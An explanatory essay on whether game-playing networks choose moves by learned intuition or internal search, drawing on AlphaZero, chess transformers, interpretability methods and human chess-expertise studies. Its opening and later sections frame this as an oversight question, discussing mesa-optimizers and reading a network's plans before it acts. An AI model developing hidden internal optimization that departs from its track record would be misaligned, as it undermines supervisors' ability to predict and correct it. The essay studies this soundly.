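# Learned intuition and explicit search inside AI planners: how to tell them apart, and what each means for oversight

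## What intuition and search mean in a game-playing program

A program that plays chess or Go can choose its move in two ways. It can use intuition, where a neural network trained on millions of earlier positions takes in the board and outputs a move at once. Or it can search, by generating possible continuations, judging where each one leads and playing the move with the best prospects. The best-known programs do both, and the two are easy to tell apart in them because engineers wrote the search by hand and attached it to the network. Some networks still play very strongly without the hand-written search, and it is harder to tell how they choose their moves. They may have stored good responses to a great many kinds of position, or training may have built some way of calculating ahead into the network itself, and you can't tell which from a strong move alone.

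Whether a system searches or relies on learned intuition matters to anyone supervising it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the main reason. A system that computes its action afresh can, with enough computing time, do things that differ arbitrarily from anything it did before. A system that relies on learned responses can go only as far as its training generalises, so its behaviour should stay fairly close to its past behaviour, and a long record of good conduct would be more informative to a supervisor. This argument is theoretical, and the post also warns that learned responses can misfire in situations unlike the training data. The distinction also matters because, if a network does form a plan before it acts, somebody might be able to read the plan in time to step in.

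### Two ways to choose a move

In these programs, a policy network gives a probability for each legal move in a position, and a value estimate is a network's prediction of how the game will end from that position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had a separate network for each. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, use a single network for both. Either way, the network produces its output in one forward pass, meaning one run from input to output with a fixed number of steps, so an easy position gets the same amount of computation as a hard one.

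A program that plays the move with the highest learned probability is using amortized intuition. It chooses from patterns that training stored in its weights, without working out consequences at the time. In people, this is usually called recognition. The term "amortized" comes from a wider family of methods. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes them as using learning to predict the solutions to similar problems that recur, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one from scratch. Training requires extra computation up front, and every later use benefits from it.

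The alternative is to compute the consequences of each move and play the one with the highest value. This requires a model of the game that gives the position resulting from any move (in chess, the rules are enough) and an assumption about the opponent, normally that they will choose the reply that is worst for the player. If each position has b legal moves and the game lasts d moves, the full tree contains about b to the power d sequences. Silver and colleagues put b at roughly 35 and d at roughly 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go. That gives about 10 to the power 123 sequences for chess and 10 to the power 360 for Go, so exhaustive search is infeasible.

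A value estimate reduces the depth of the search tree because the program can stop after a few moves and have the network evaluate the resulting position. A policy network reduces the tree's breadth because the program can focus on plausible moves. In chess, considering only three candidates at each step reduces a tree three moves deep from about 43,000 lines to 27.

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, is a hand-written search that repeatedly explores promising lines and plays the move it visited most. Early versions judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, hence the name. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value estimate instead of these random games. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move with the largest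 Q + U. Q is the average value found below that move so far, and U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times it has been visited. A move the network rates as probable therefore gets early attention, and its bonus shrinks as the visits add up. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result updates the averages of all the moves on the path.

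The search in these programs depends heavily on intuition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional engine of the time, and still lost none of their 100 games. But search also adds a great deal of strength. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network gave the highest probability. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, which rated 3,144 with search.

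### How training turns search into intuition

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and the policy network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. The opponent has two replies to each. Values run from 0 (a certain loss for the player) to 1 (a certain win).

| Move | Network's probability | Value after one reply | Value after the other reply | Value if the opponent replies well | Share of search visits |
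|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |

Using intuition alone, the program plays A, which looks attractive and nearly wins if the opponent replies carelessly. With search, the program finds the opponent's good reply, which leaves A worth only 0.1. B is worth at least 0.5 whatever the opponent does, so the program picks B.

MCTS reaches the same result a little indirectly because it averages values instead of taking the strict worst case. Its early simulations favour A because of the 0.7. Once the tree contains the damaging reply, the simulations select it as the opponent's move more and more often, and A's average falls. If nine in ten of the visits below A go through that reply, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. B's average must stay between 0.5 and 0.6. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network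 because its evaluation errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas a strict worst-case rule would carry the biggest error to the root.

If the search's visits split 20/80 in favour of B, training moves the network's probabilities towards that split. Cross-entropy measures the mismatch. It is the negative of the sum, over all moves, of the search's share times the natural logarithm of the network's probability. Before training, this gives −(0.2 × ln 0.7 + 0.8 × ln 0.3), about 1.03. When the network's probabilities reach 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.50, the lowest possible for that target. Given the same position again, the network picks B immediately, without a search through the opponent's replies.

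AlphaZero's training repeats this step on an enormous scale. The program plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move, and stores every position together with the search's visit shares π and the final result z (−1, 0 or 1). It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second is the cross-entropy just described, where p is the network's move probabilities. The last keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches supply better targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the Go version of this loop as a program that becomes its own teacher. Chess training started from random play and ran through 44 million games.

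Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea under the name expert iteration. Their slow "expert" is a tree search and their fast "apprentice" is a network that imitates it, and they compare the pair to deliberate reasoning and intuition in people. Their experiments in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, show how much a network can learn from a search. They trained one network on the single move the search chose, and another on visit shares, the share of the search's visits that each move received. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was some 50 Elo points stronger. This is probably because visit shares also show how close the decision was, so training can prioritize accuracy on the moves that matter. After further training,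 the network trained on visit shares won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, which ran 10,000 simulations for every move.

The network also improves the search. When Anthony and colleagues used it to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. With twice as many simulations but no network, the search won only 56% against the same opponent.

The 87 wins complicate the question of what goes on inside a network, because they show that a single forward pass can play as well as a search of 10,000 simulations. Similarly, AlphaGo's policy network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Playing strength therefore cannot show whether a network is calculating.

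### What the weights might contain

This kind of training rewards the network for reproducing the search's output, regardless of how the network produces it. The loss falls whether the weights store a vast number of patterns and their usual answers or encode a procedure for finding the answer.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe the alternatives in chess terms, using the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. A network might play a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) only because the arrangement of the pieces resembles forks that worked in training, or it might represent the moves that follow the fork and use them to choose its move.

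There are general arguments on both sides of whether such a network relies on rules of thumb or runs a search internally, and the training method alone can't settle the question. Jenner and colleagues point to evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which is consistent with a large collection of rules of thumb. Conjecture's post adds that a pass of fixed length, with no loops or branching, is poorly suited to search. But the same post allows that for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem. In that case, training could produce a search inside the network, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer.

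Look-ahead means choosing the current move using a representation of future moves, possibly along a single line of play. In the example above, a network would be looking ahead if it represented the opponent's damaging reply to A and chose B for that reason. Search also requires the network to generate several possible lines, evaluate them and choose among them. Evidence that a network represents one good continuation is therefore evidence of look-ahead, but it does not show whether the network considered any others.

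Planning means forming a sequence of future actions, evaluating its consequences and using it to guide the current action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition for a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Older definitions required an explicit model of the environment, but this one requires only that the agent predict the consequences of its actions in some way, so we can ask whether a network plans even if nobody designed it to. An agent could meet this definition by checking and repairing a single plan, without comparing several.

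### Four ways of looking inside

Because behaviour doesn't settle the question, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Studies of game-playing networks mostly use four methods, which support different conclusions. Papers are not always careful about which conclusions their methods support. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions its causal claims needed.

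A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen fact from a network's activations. A researcher might record activations from thousands of chess positions, train the probe to identify the move the player should make two turns later, and test it on new positions. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. But a complex enough probe could work out the answer itself, so accuracy is stronger evidence when the probe is simple. Bush and colleagues also train the same kind of probe on the raw board and check that it does much worse. The more serious worry is that the network may never use the information the probe finds. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is not Causality*, tested this with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to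 27% of the answers. Deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

Activation patching directly tests whether a network's output depends on an internal activation, by replacing that activation with the one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves an activation from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome to Paris. For a chess network, the two inputs can be boards that differ by one piece.

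Putting an activation from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting a normal activation into an altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A component can pass only one of these tests. For example, if the network needs two components together, damaging either one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Both tests cover only what differs between the two inputs.

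Researchers usually patch one place at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that a component's measured effect might change when another component changes, and that single patches generally cannot reveal this. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the kind of interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible when they patched two places together. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because in the one well-known circuit where they measured the change directly, the effect moved by a median of only 2.62% of its usual size.

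Ablation sets part of a network's computation to zero to measure what it contributes. It needs no second input, but it is less precise because it removes everything that part carried, and such zeros may never occur in normal operation. A large drop in performance could therefore come from general disruption. A small drop is also ambiguous, because other components sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

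Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations to change its behaviour. If a probe has found a direction that seems to stand for "push this box left", a researcher can add it and see whether the agent then pushes the box left. If it does, the direction can control the behaviour, which a probe alone could not show. This is weaker evidence about how the network works without steering, because a strong enough push might act through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Failure proves little, because the direction a probe finds may be the wrong one to add. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that two sets of directions classified a language model's errors almost equally well (51.2% and 51.5%) but clearly differed from each other.

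Bush and colleagues therefore use the methods in sequence. They probe for the parts of a plan, check whether those parts develop and improve as the network computes, and then alter them to see whether the agent follows the altered plan.

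## How human experts combine recognition and search

Psychologists have asked since the 1940s whether strong chess players recognise good moves or calculate them. They can't patch or ablate parts of a player's brain as researchers do with neural networks, so they rely on what players say while thinking, their memory of positions and how much worse they play when hurried. Everyone in the debate agrees that experts do both, but they disagree about which of the two makes a strong player better than a weak one.

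### How far ahead strong players look

The debate began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, whose *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) is a revised translation of a study from 1946. He asked players, some of them world-class, to think aloud while choosing a move. The psychologist Fernand Gobet later gave one of the same positions to 48 Swiss players and compared their results with those of de Groot's players in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998). Some of the results are below, where depth counts each side's turn as one move and "experts" are strong amateurs, rated about 2,000 to 2,200 Elo.

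| Average per player | 1946 grandmasters (5) | 1946 experts (5) | Swiss masters (12) | Swiss class B players (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Positions considered | 35.0 | 30.8 | 58.0 | 33.9 |
| Deepest line | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Average depth | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

De Groot's grandmasters found far better moves than his experts, although both groups considered about the same number of positions, to about the same depth. But each group had only five players, and the number of positions they considered varied a lot (the grandmasters averaged 35, with a standard deviation of nearly 24). The psychologist Dennis Holding, who became the main critic of the recognition view, objected that such a small study could easily miss a real difference in search.

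In Gobet's larger sample, average search depth rose by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 Elo points, although the number of positions searched and the length of the deepest line did not differ reliably between skill levels. Masters were also more selective, considering an average of 3.2 different first moves, compared with 6.5 for class A players, who are rated 1,800 to 2,000. The deepest line in the study, 23 moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player kept going because he couldn't judge the positions until he reached a very simple endgame.

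The amount of search explains only part of why better players chose better moves. Elo rating accounted for 29.2% of the variation in move quality, and for 17.6% after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched. He thinks pattern recognition probably explains part of the remainder. However, he had no direct measure of recognition, and the stronger players may have calculated more accurately, which a count of positions doesn't capture.

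These figures also come from a single position, and perhaps an easy one, since a player can establish White's advantage without looking more than nine moves ahead. When Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions instead, they found that skill strongly affected the depth and speed of search and the number of positions considered. Pertti Saariluoma, however, found that in tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, masters rated around 2,200 considered 52 positions at an average depth of 5.1, while an international master and a grandmaster considered only 23, at a depth of 3.6.

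Seventy years after de Groot's original study, *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (2011) repeated it with two positions and 22 players, from class A to grandmaster. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. The results supported de Groot's overall conclusions. Together, these studies suggest that strong players can search deeper and will if a position requires it, but that you can't reliably tell how good a player is from how deep they search.

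### Skill as a store of patterns

If grandmasters often look no further ahead than weaker players, they may be seeing something different from the start. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) investigated this with a memory task devised by de Groot. They showed a master, a class A player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With real middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

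The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. If short-term memory has room for only about five chunks, a master who can rebuild 20 pieces must be packing four or five into each. Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more between placing pieces as the boundary between chunks. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, supports the two-second cut-off, although its masters used substantially larger chunks than the 1973 master did.

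Chunks are also supposed to explain how players choose moves. Each works like the "if" part of a rule, so recognising a certain arrangement of pawns around the king, for example, brings a particular attack to mind. The player may have worked out that attack slowly at first, but now remembers it. This closely resembles amortized intuition in a network. Simon's group estimated from a computer simulation that expertise requires between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, which would take at least ten years to learn.

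The recall experiment is good evidence that masters have such a store, but weaker evidence that they use it to pick moves. Rebuilding a board is a different task from playing, and good recall might be a by-product of chess skill rather than its cause. The contrast between real and random boards is also smaller than it first seemed. In later experiments, stronger players remembered random positions slightly better too, presumably because a few familiar groups turn up by chance.

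### Holding's challenge and the reply

Holding (1985, 1992) argued that chess skill consists of searching further ahead, evaluating the resulting positions more accurately and drawing on general knowledge instead of a stock of specific patterns. He thought that chunks were too small to suggest useful moves. He also argued that recognising the position on the board could explain where a player starts looking but not how they analyse later positions.

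His best evidence came from an experiment with Robert Reynolds in 1982. They showed random positions to players ranging from novices to experts. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones, but they were still more effective at searching for the best move. Skill therefore helped even when nobody could recognise the starting position.

Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, answer that recognition happens throughout the search. A player imagines a move, "sees" the resulting position and recognises patterns in it, which suggest the next move to consider. A memory test on the starting position would not measure this later recognition. The reply is reasonable, and Chase and Simon had described this process in 1973. But it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any skilled search can be attributed to recognition.

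*Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making* (Gobet, 2004) puts the number of legal continuations six moves deep from an average middle-game chess position at about 1.8 billion. Grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 before choosing a move, so something must select those 100. Gobet and Simon object that Holding never explained how this selection happens, whereas they propose a mechanism.

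They did accept two of Holding's criticisms. Masters' chunks were much larger than Chase and Simon had thought, up to 17 pieces on average, and experts can store new information in long-term memory faster than the original theory allowed. The revised theory adds templates, large chunks with slots for details that vary. A template might represent a typical position from a certain opening, with slots for pieces that could stand on several squares. It can also include likely moves, plans and a judgement of which side is better.

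Templates could increase search by suggesting moves, which makes it easier to look deeper, but they could also reduce it by supplying a ready-made evaluation, which makes looking deeper less necessary. In AlphaZero, the policy network similarly suggests moves and the value estimate evaluates positions. Gobet suggests that players may learn the moves before the evaluations, in which case search would first increase with skill and then decline. This pattern matches Saariluoma's results, but Gobet offered the explanation after those results were known.

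*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) also turned the theory into a computer program. With 150,000 chunks, which put it at roughly grandmaster level, the program generated 62% of the moves it considered from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. These figures show that the theory can be made precise, but they describe the program and were not measured in people.

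### Taking time away

Recognition is almost instant and search is slow, so several researchers have tried to separate them by giving chess players less time. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared moves from speed chess with moves from ordinary games and found only a small loss of quality. However, they relied on two grandmasters' ratings of the moves, which did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are at least 400 Elo points weaker, even in ordinary games. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that speed makes little difference.

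Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* reports that his median performance was 2,682 Elo once four more matches were added. That is within the range of retrospective ratings for the world-class grandmasters in the 1946 study at their best (2,560 to 2,690).

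Kasparov had to divide his time between the boards, but at a normal pace of about three minutes a move, eight boards would still leave him over 20 seconds for each. Gobet puts the human limit at perhaps eight positions a minute, so Kasparov could have examined about three in that time. His results are good evidence that world-class play doesn't need extensive search, but they cannot show that he played without any search.

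Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a more objective measure. They compared rapid games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters had less than 30 seconds a move, with slow games between the same players at about three minutes a move. A chess program counted blunders, usually defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. In blindfold games, played at about the rapid pace without sight of the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

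Both sides took this result as support for their view. Chabris and Hearst considered the 36.5% increase in blunders substantial and took it as evidence for search. Gobet replied that if search were the key to skill, a sixfold cut in time should have increased blunders by more than that. He also pointed out that the program detects only gross mistakes, while top-level games are more often lost through an accumulation of small ones.

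Gobet's argument from the sixfold cut in thinking time is weaker than it looks, because the number of positions to search grows so quickly with depth. A player who considers three candidates at every step would lose less than two moves of depth with a sixth of the time, so one might expect only a modest rise in blunders even from a player who depends on calculation. Neither side had a theory precise enough to predict how large the rise would be.

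Speed chess also ranks players in much the same order as slow chess. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, cite an analysis in which results at about five seconds a move shared 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings. This is evidence for recognition only if we assume that nobody has time to calculate in speed chess. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) disputes that assumption and concludes that stronger players also calculate more accurately. If so, the same people could do best at both speeds partly because they calculate better.

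Other researchers have distracted players instead of limiting their time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described an international master who did well against a slightly weaker opponent while adding up numbers read aloud to him. They concluded that experts can play fluently without conscious planning. In controlled experiments with many more players, Robbins and colleagues (1995) found that players chose substantially worse moves while doing a similar distracting task. These experiments used tactical positions, where calculation matters most, so players might manage better on intuition in quiet positions.

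### Estimating depth from the moves themselves

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used people's moves to estimate how far ahead they plan, without asking them to think aloud or assuming that speed prevents search. They taught people a new game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board, and fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting simple features, searches the most promising continuations, discards weak ones and sometimes overlooks a feature. Planning depth is the length of the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides found by the model's search.

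Depth in this sense is a property of the model, so the researchers checked whether the model matches what people do. It correctly predicted 41% of moves it had not been fitted to. Its search also predicted how long people took (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but the model was fitted to people's choices, not to their response times or eye movements.

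Thirty people then played over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players' judgement of positions did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also increased over their first 100 games. Their judgement improved too, but it started at a lower level.

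This study is the clearest evidence that people plan further ahead as they get better at a game. It is less informative about grandmasters, because a hundred games is very little practice compared with the ten years of study in Chase and Simon's theory, and because *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes the game as relatively simple. The study also leaves a role for recognition. Better players were better at remembering exactly those features that the model uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan deeper, which is close to Gobet and Simon's view.

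The study's time-pressure experiment helps in interpreting the work on speed chess. Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated search depth increased with the time allowed, but they played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features in the slower games, which cancelled out the benefit. Anyone who measured only playing strength would have concluded that extra time, and therefore search, made no difference, even though the estimated amount of search had changed.

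### When intuition deserves trust

Quick recognition works well in some fields and badly in others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person notices reliably indicate what will happen. The person must also have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. They warn that feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

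Chess easily meets the requirement for regularity, and serious players get plenty of practice with clear results. Fires are less regular, but Gobet and Chassy report that Klein's fire commanders often took the right action under great time pressure without considering any alternative. Fires apparently offer enough reliable cues for an experienced commander to learn from.

Even in a game with fixed rules, experts need practice with the particular kind of position they face. Peter Jansen compared grandmasters' play with perfect computer play in endings where one side has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. Textbooks treat this ending as elementary and give it only a few pages. World-class grandmasters took on average four times as many moves to win as necessary, and in many cases would only have drawn. Even grandmasters rarely get to practise this ending.

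### What players can report about their decisions

Much of this indirect testing is necessary because players can't fully explain how they chose a move. One of the Swiss players, rated 2,001, spent 13 minutes thinking aloud and went through 52 positions in 12 lines. His account shows which lines he examined and why he rejected some of them, but it is much less clear where his ideas came from. He introduced one knight move only as "the first move that comes to my mind". The pawn move he finally played also just occurred to him, about halfway through, and it scored 1 out of 5.

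The recognition theory would lead us to expect this. Chase and Simon thought that players perceive the board so quickly that they probably can't introspect on it, so they timed people placing pieces instead of asking them what they saw. According to Gobet's *Expert Memory* (1998), De Groot similarly thought that players can put some of their knowledge into words, but not the intuitive experience that guides how they proceed.

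Players' reports of their calculation can also be incomplete. In experiments reviewed by Gobet and Simon, occupying people's inner speech did not harm their chess, but occupying their visual imagination did. A player who thinks aloud is therefore translating images into words, and may leave steps out. In the four-in-a-row study, the model's estimate of planning depth was four to six moves, more than participants described. The participants may still have been right, because the model often continues searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates.

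### Signs to look for in any player

These studies suggest several ways to test how much a player relies on search, and researchers can apply them to networks as well as people. Reducing thinking time is most informative when the test compares positions that need calculation with positions that don't. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) compared two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times in online games. In one, the move that a chess program initially ranks highest is still the best after a long search. In the other, a long search finds a different move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

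Extra time made no difference to the quality of people's moves in the first position, but in the second their moves improved with more time and then levelled off. We would expect this if people calculate when it helps. The weaker players gained most, while the stronger ones already chose quite good moves in the fastest games, because they either recognised those moves or calculated faster. With only two positions, it is hard to know how general the pattern is.

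Another test is to vary how many moves ahead the solution lies. A player who searches should start to fail when the solution is further ahead than they can look, while a player who relies on recognition should be affected less by the number of moves than by whether the pattern is familiar. But deep problems are usually unfamiliar as well, so a fair test has to vary depth and familiarity separately. Saariluoma did this with positions that contained two forced checkmates, a short unusual one and a longer standard one. Masters usually played the longer one. This suggests that recognition directed what they looked at, although a player who searches and stops at the first winning line could do the same.

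**Unfamiliar positions** should hurt recognition more than search. Holding and Reynolds tested this with random boards, and a reply to their work was that familiar patterns can reappear after a few moves. If so, a better test would use positions that stay unfamiliar along the whole line the player must calculate, not just at the start.

Changes in confidence might also indicate search. A player who recognises a move should favour it immediately, while one who calculates should become more confident after finding a line that works. The evidence for this is thin. In the position that rewarded calculation, Kuperwajs and colleagues found that strong players' choices became more alike when they had more time, but agreement between players doesn't show that any one of them became more confident. Confidence could also rise because a player has looked at the same move for longer. A better test would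 change a detail that matters only several moves into the line, such as a piece that guards the final square. If the player was relying on that line, their confidence in the first move should fall.

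## The view that networks play by recognition

The recognition view of chess networks closely resembles the argument about grandmasters. It holds that a network that plays well without a hand-written search relies on amortized intuition alone, combining a very large number of stored patterns to pick each move.

Since training rewards the right move however the network reaches it, a network should end up with whichever method is easiest to learn. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer, gives a reason why that method might not be search. Training changes the weights in small steps toward better results. Learning to recognize a single pattern, such as a knight fork, improves play a little even if the network has learned nothing else. But a search has to generate moves, keep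 track of the resulting positions and compare them, and it may not help until most of these parts work.

A forward pass also allows few sequential steps for search. Typical chess networks have about 15 to 20 layers, and each layer runs once. To search five moves ahead, a network would have to work out each move from the one before, and do this for several lines of play. Training can run for a million steps, so it makes sense for most of the computation to happen then.

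### Whether rules of thumb could be enough

Even if search is hard to learn, a network might need it to play well. Hubinger and colleagues argued that this becomes more likely as the environment gets more varied, and illustrated the point with a simple model. Suppose training can apply a total amount P of optimization, and the network will face N situations that each need completely different behaviour. If training spends f(x) on building a network that can apply an amount x of its own optimization whenever it acts, the total for each situation is

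(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, but the network can apply all of x to the situation it currently faces. With a million situations, a unit of tuning effort adds only a millionth of a unit to each, so search becomes more attractive as N grows. Hubinger and colleagues gave chess and Go as examples of games where heuristics (rules of thumb) alone do not scale. They thought a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally.

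In the online comments on this part of the paper, a critic argued the opposite, that heuristics could be enough for any level of play. The critic's intuition was that a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well, given a big enough network and perhaps all the computing power in the world to train it. Adding search might still improve such a network. One of the paper's authors replied that AlphaZero's network without search was probably about as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. The author also suspected that the network was already doing some search internally.

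Chess seems to fit the critic's claim better than it fits the model. A fork works in much the same way wherever it occurs on the board, so training on one position also improves play in many others, whereas in the model every situation needs completely different behaviour.

Heuristics can't be enough for every task. Another commenter described a game in which players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, a hash function scrambles the string so that even a tiny change in the input gives an unrelated output. The first player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. A search can check all 1,024 possible sequences, but the string contains no pattern that indicates who is winning. The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define "realistic".

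The claim also has to be limited to familiar positions, because a stored pattern helps only in positions that resemble the ones it came from. And the claim is only that a network could play well on heuristics alone. Such a network might still have learned to search.

### How strong networks are without a search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by imitating a chess engine that uses search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the engine, Stockfish 16, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates.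 The largest had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and plays the highest-scoring one.

In blitz (fast) games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable. On puzzles that require a whole sequence of correct moves, the network solved 95.4%, almost as many as AlphaZero searching with 400 simulations (95.6%).

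The network also had clear weaknesses. In a tournament between programs it rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that it had learned from. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. In completely winning positions it sometimes switched between ways to win, and could end up drawing or even losing. Ruoss and colleagues partly fixed this by having Stockfish, which does search, choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%.

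Newer networks are stronger and need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and adjusts the connections between squares to suit how pieces move. When it plays the move with the highest probability, using a single forward pass, it rates 2,374 on a scale where Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rates 2,299, and it uses less than a fiftieth of the computation. Evaluating the position after every legal move raises its rating to 2,466, but this amounts to a hand-written search one move deep.

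*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier report by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team on this family of networks, gives an example that fits the recognition view well. In one position, the network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the game as a draw. It was a draw because the weaker side had a fortress, a set-up that the opponent can't break down. Looking further ahead helps little in such a position because nothing important changes however long the line gets, so a player has to recognise the fortress.

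Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to make the 2,374-rated network stronger by having it play against itself without any search. The best version gained only about 17 Elo points (±8), and accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to at most 94.9%. They describe such networks as master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster". The evidence of how these networks perform against people comes from online blitz games and one five-game exhibition against a player rated 2,100. Nobody has tested them in slow games.

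### Why strength doesn't settle the question

Like the earlier results in Hex and Go, these ratings fit both views. Choosing between the views based on playing strength alone would require an independent estimate of how well a network could play using only heuristics, and nobody has one.

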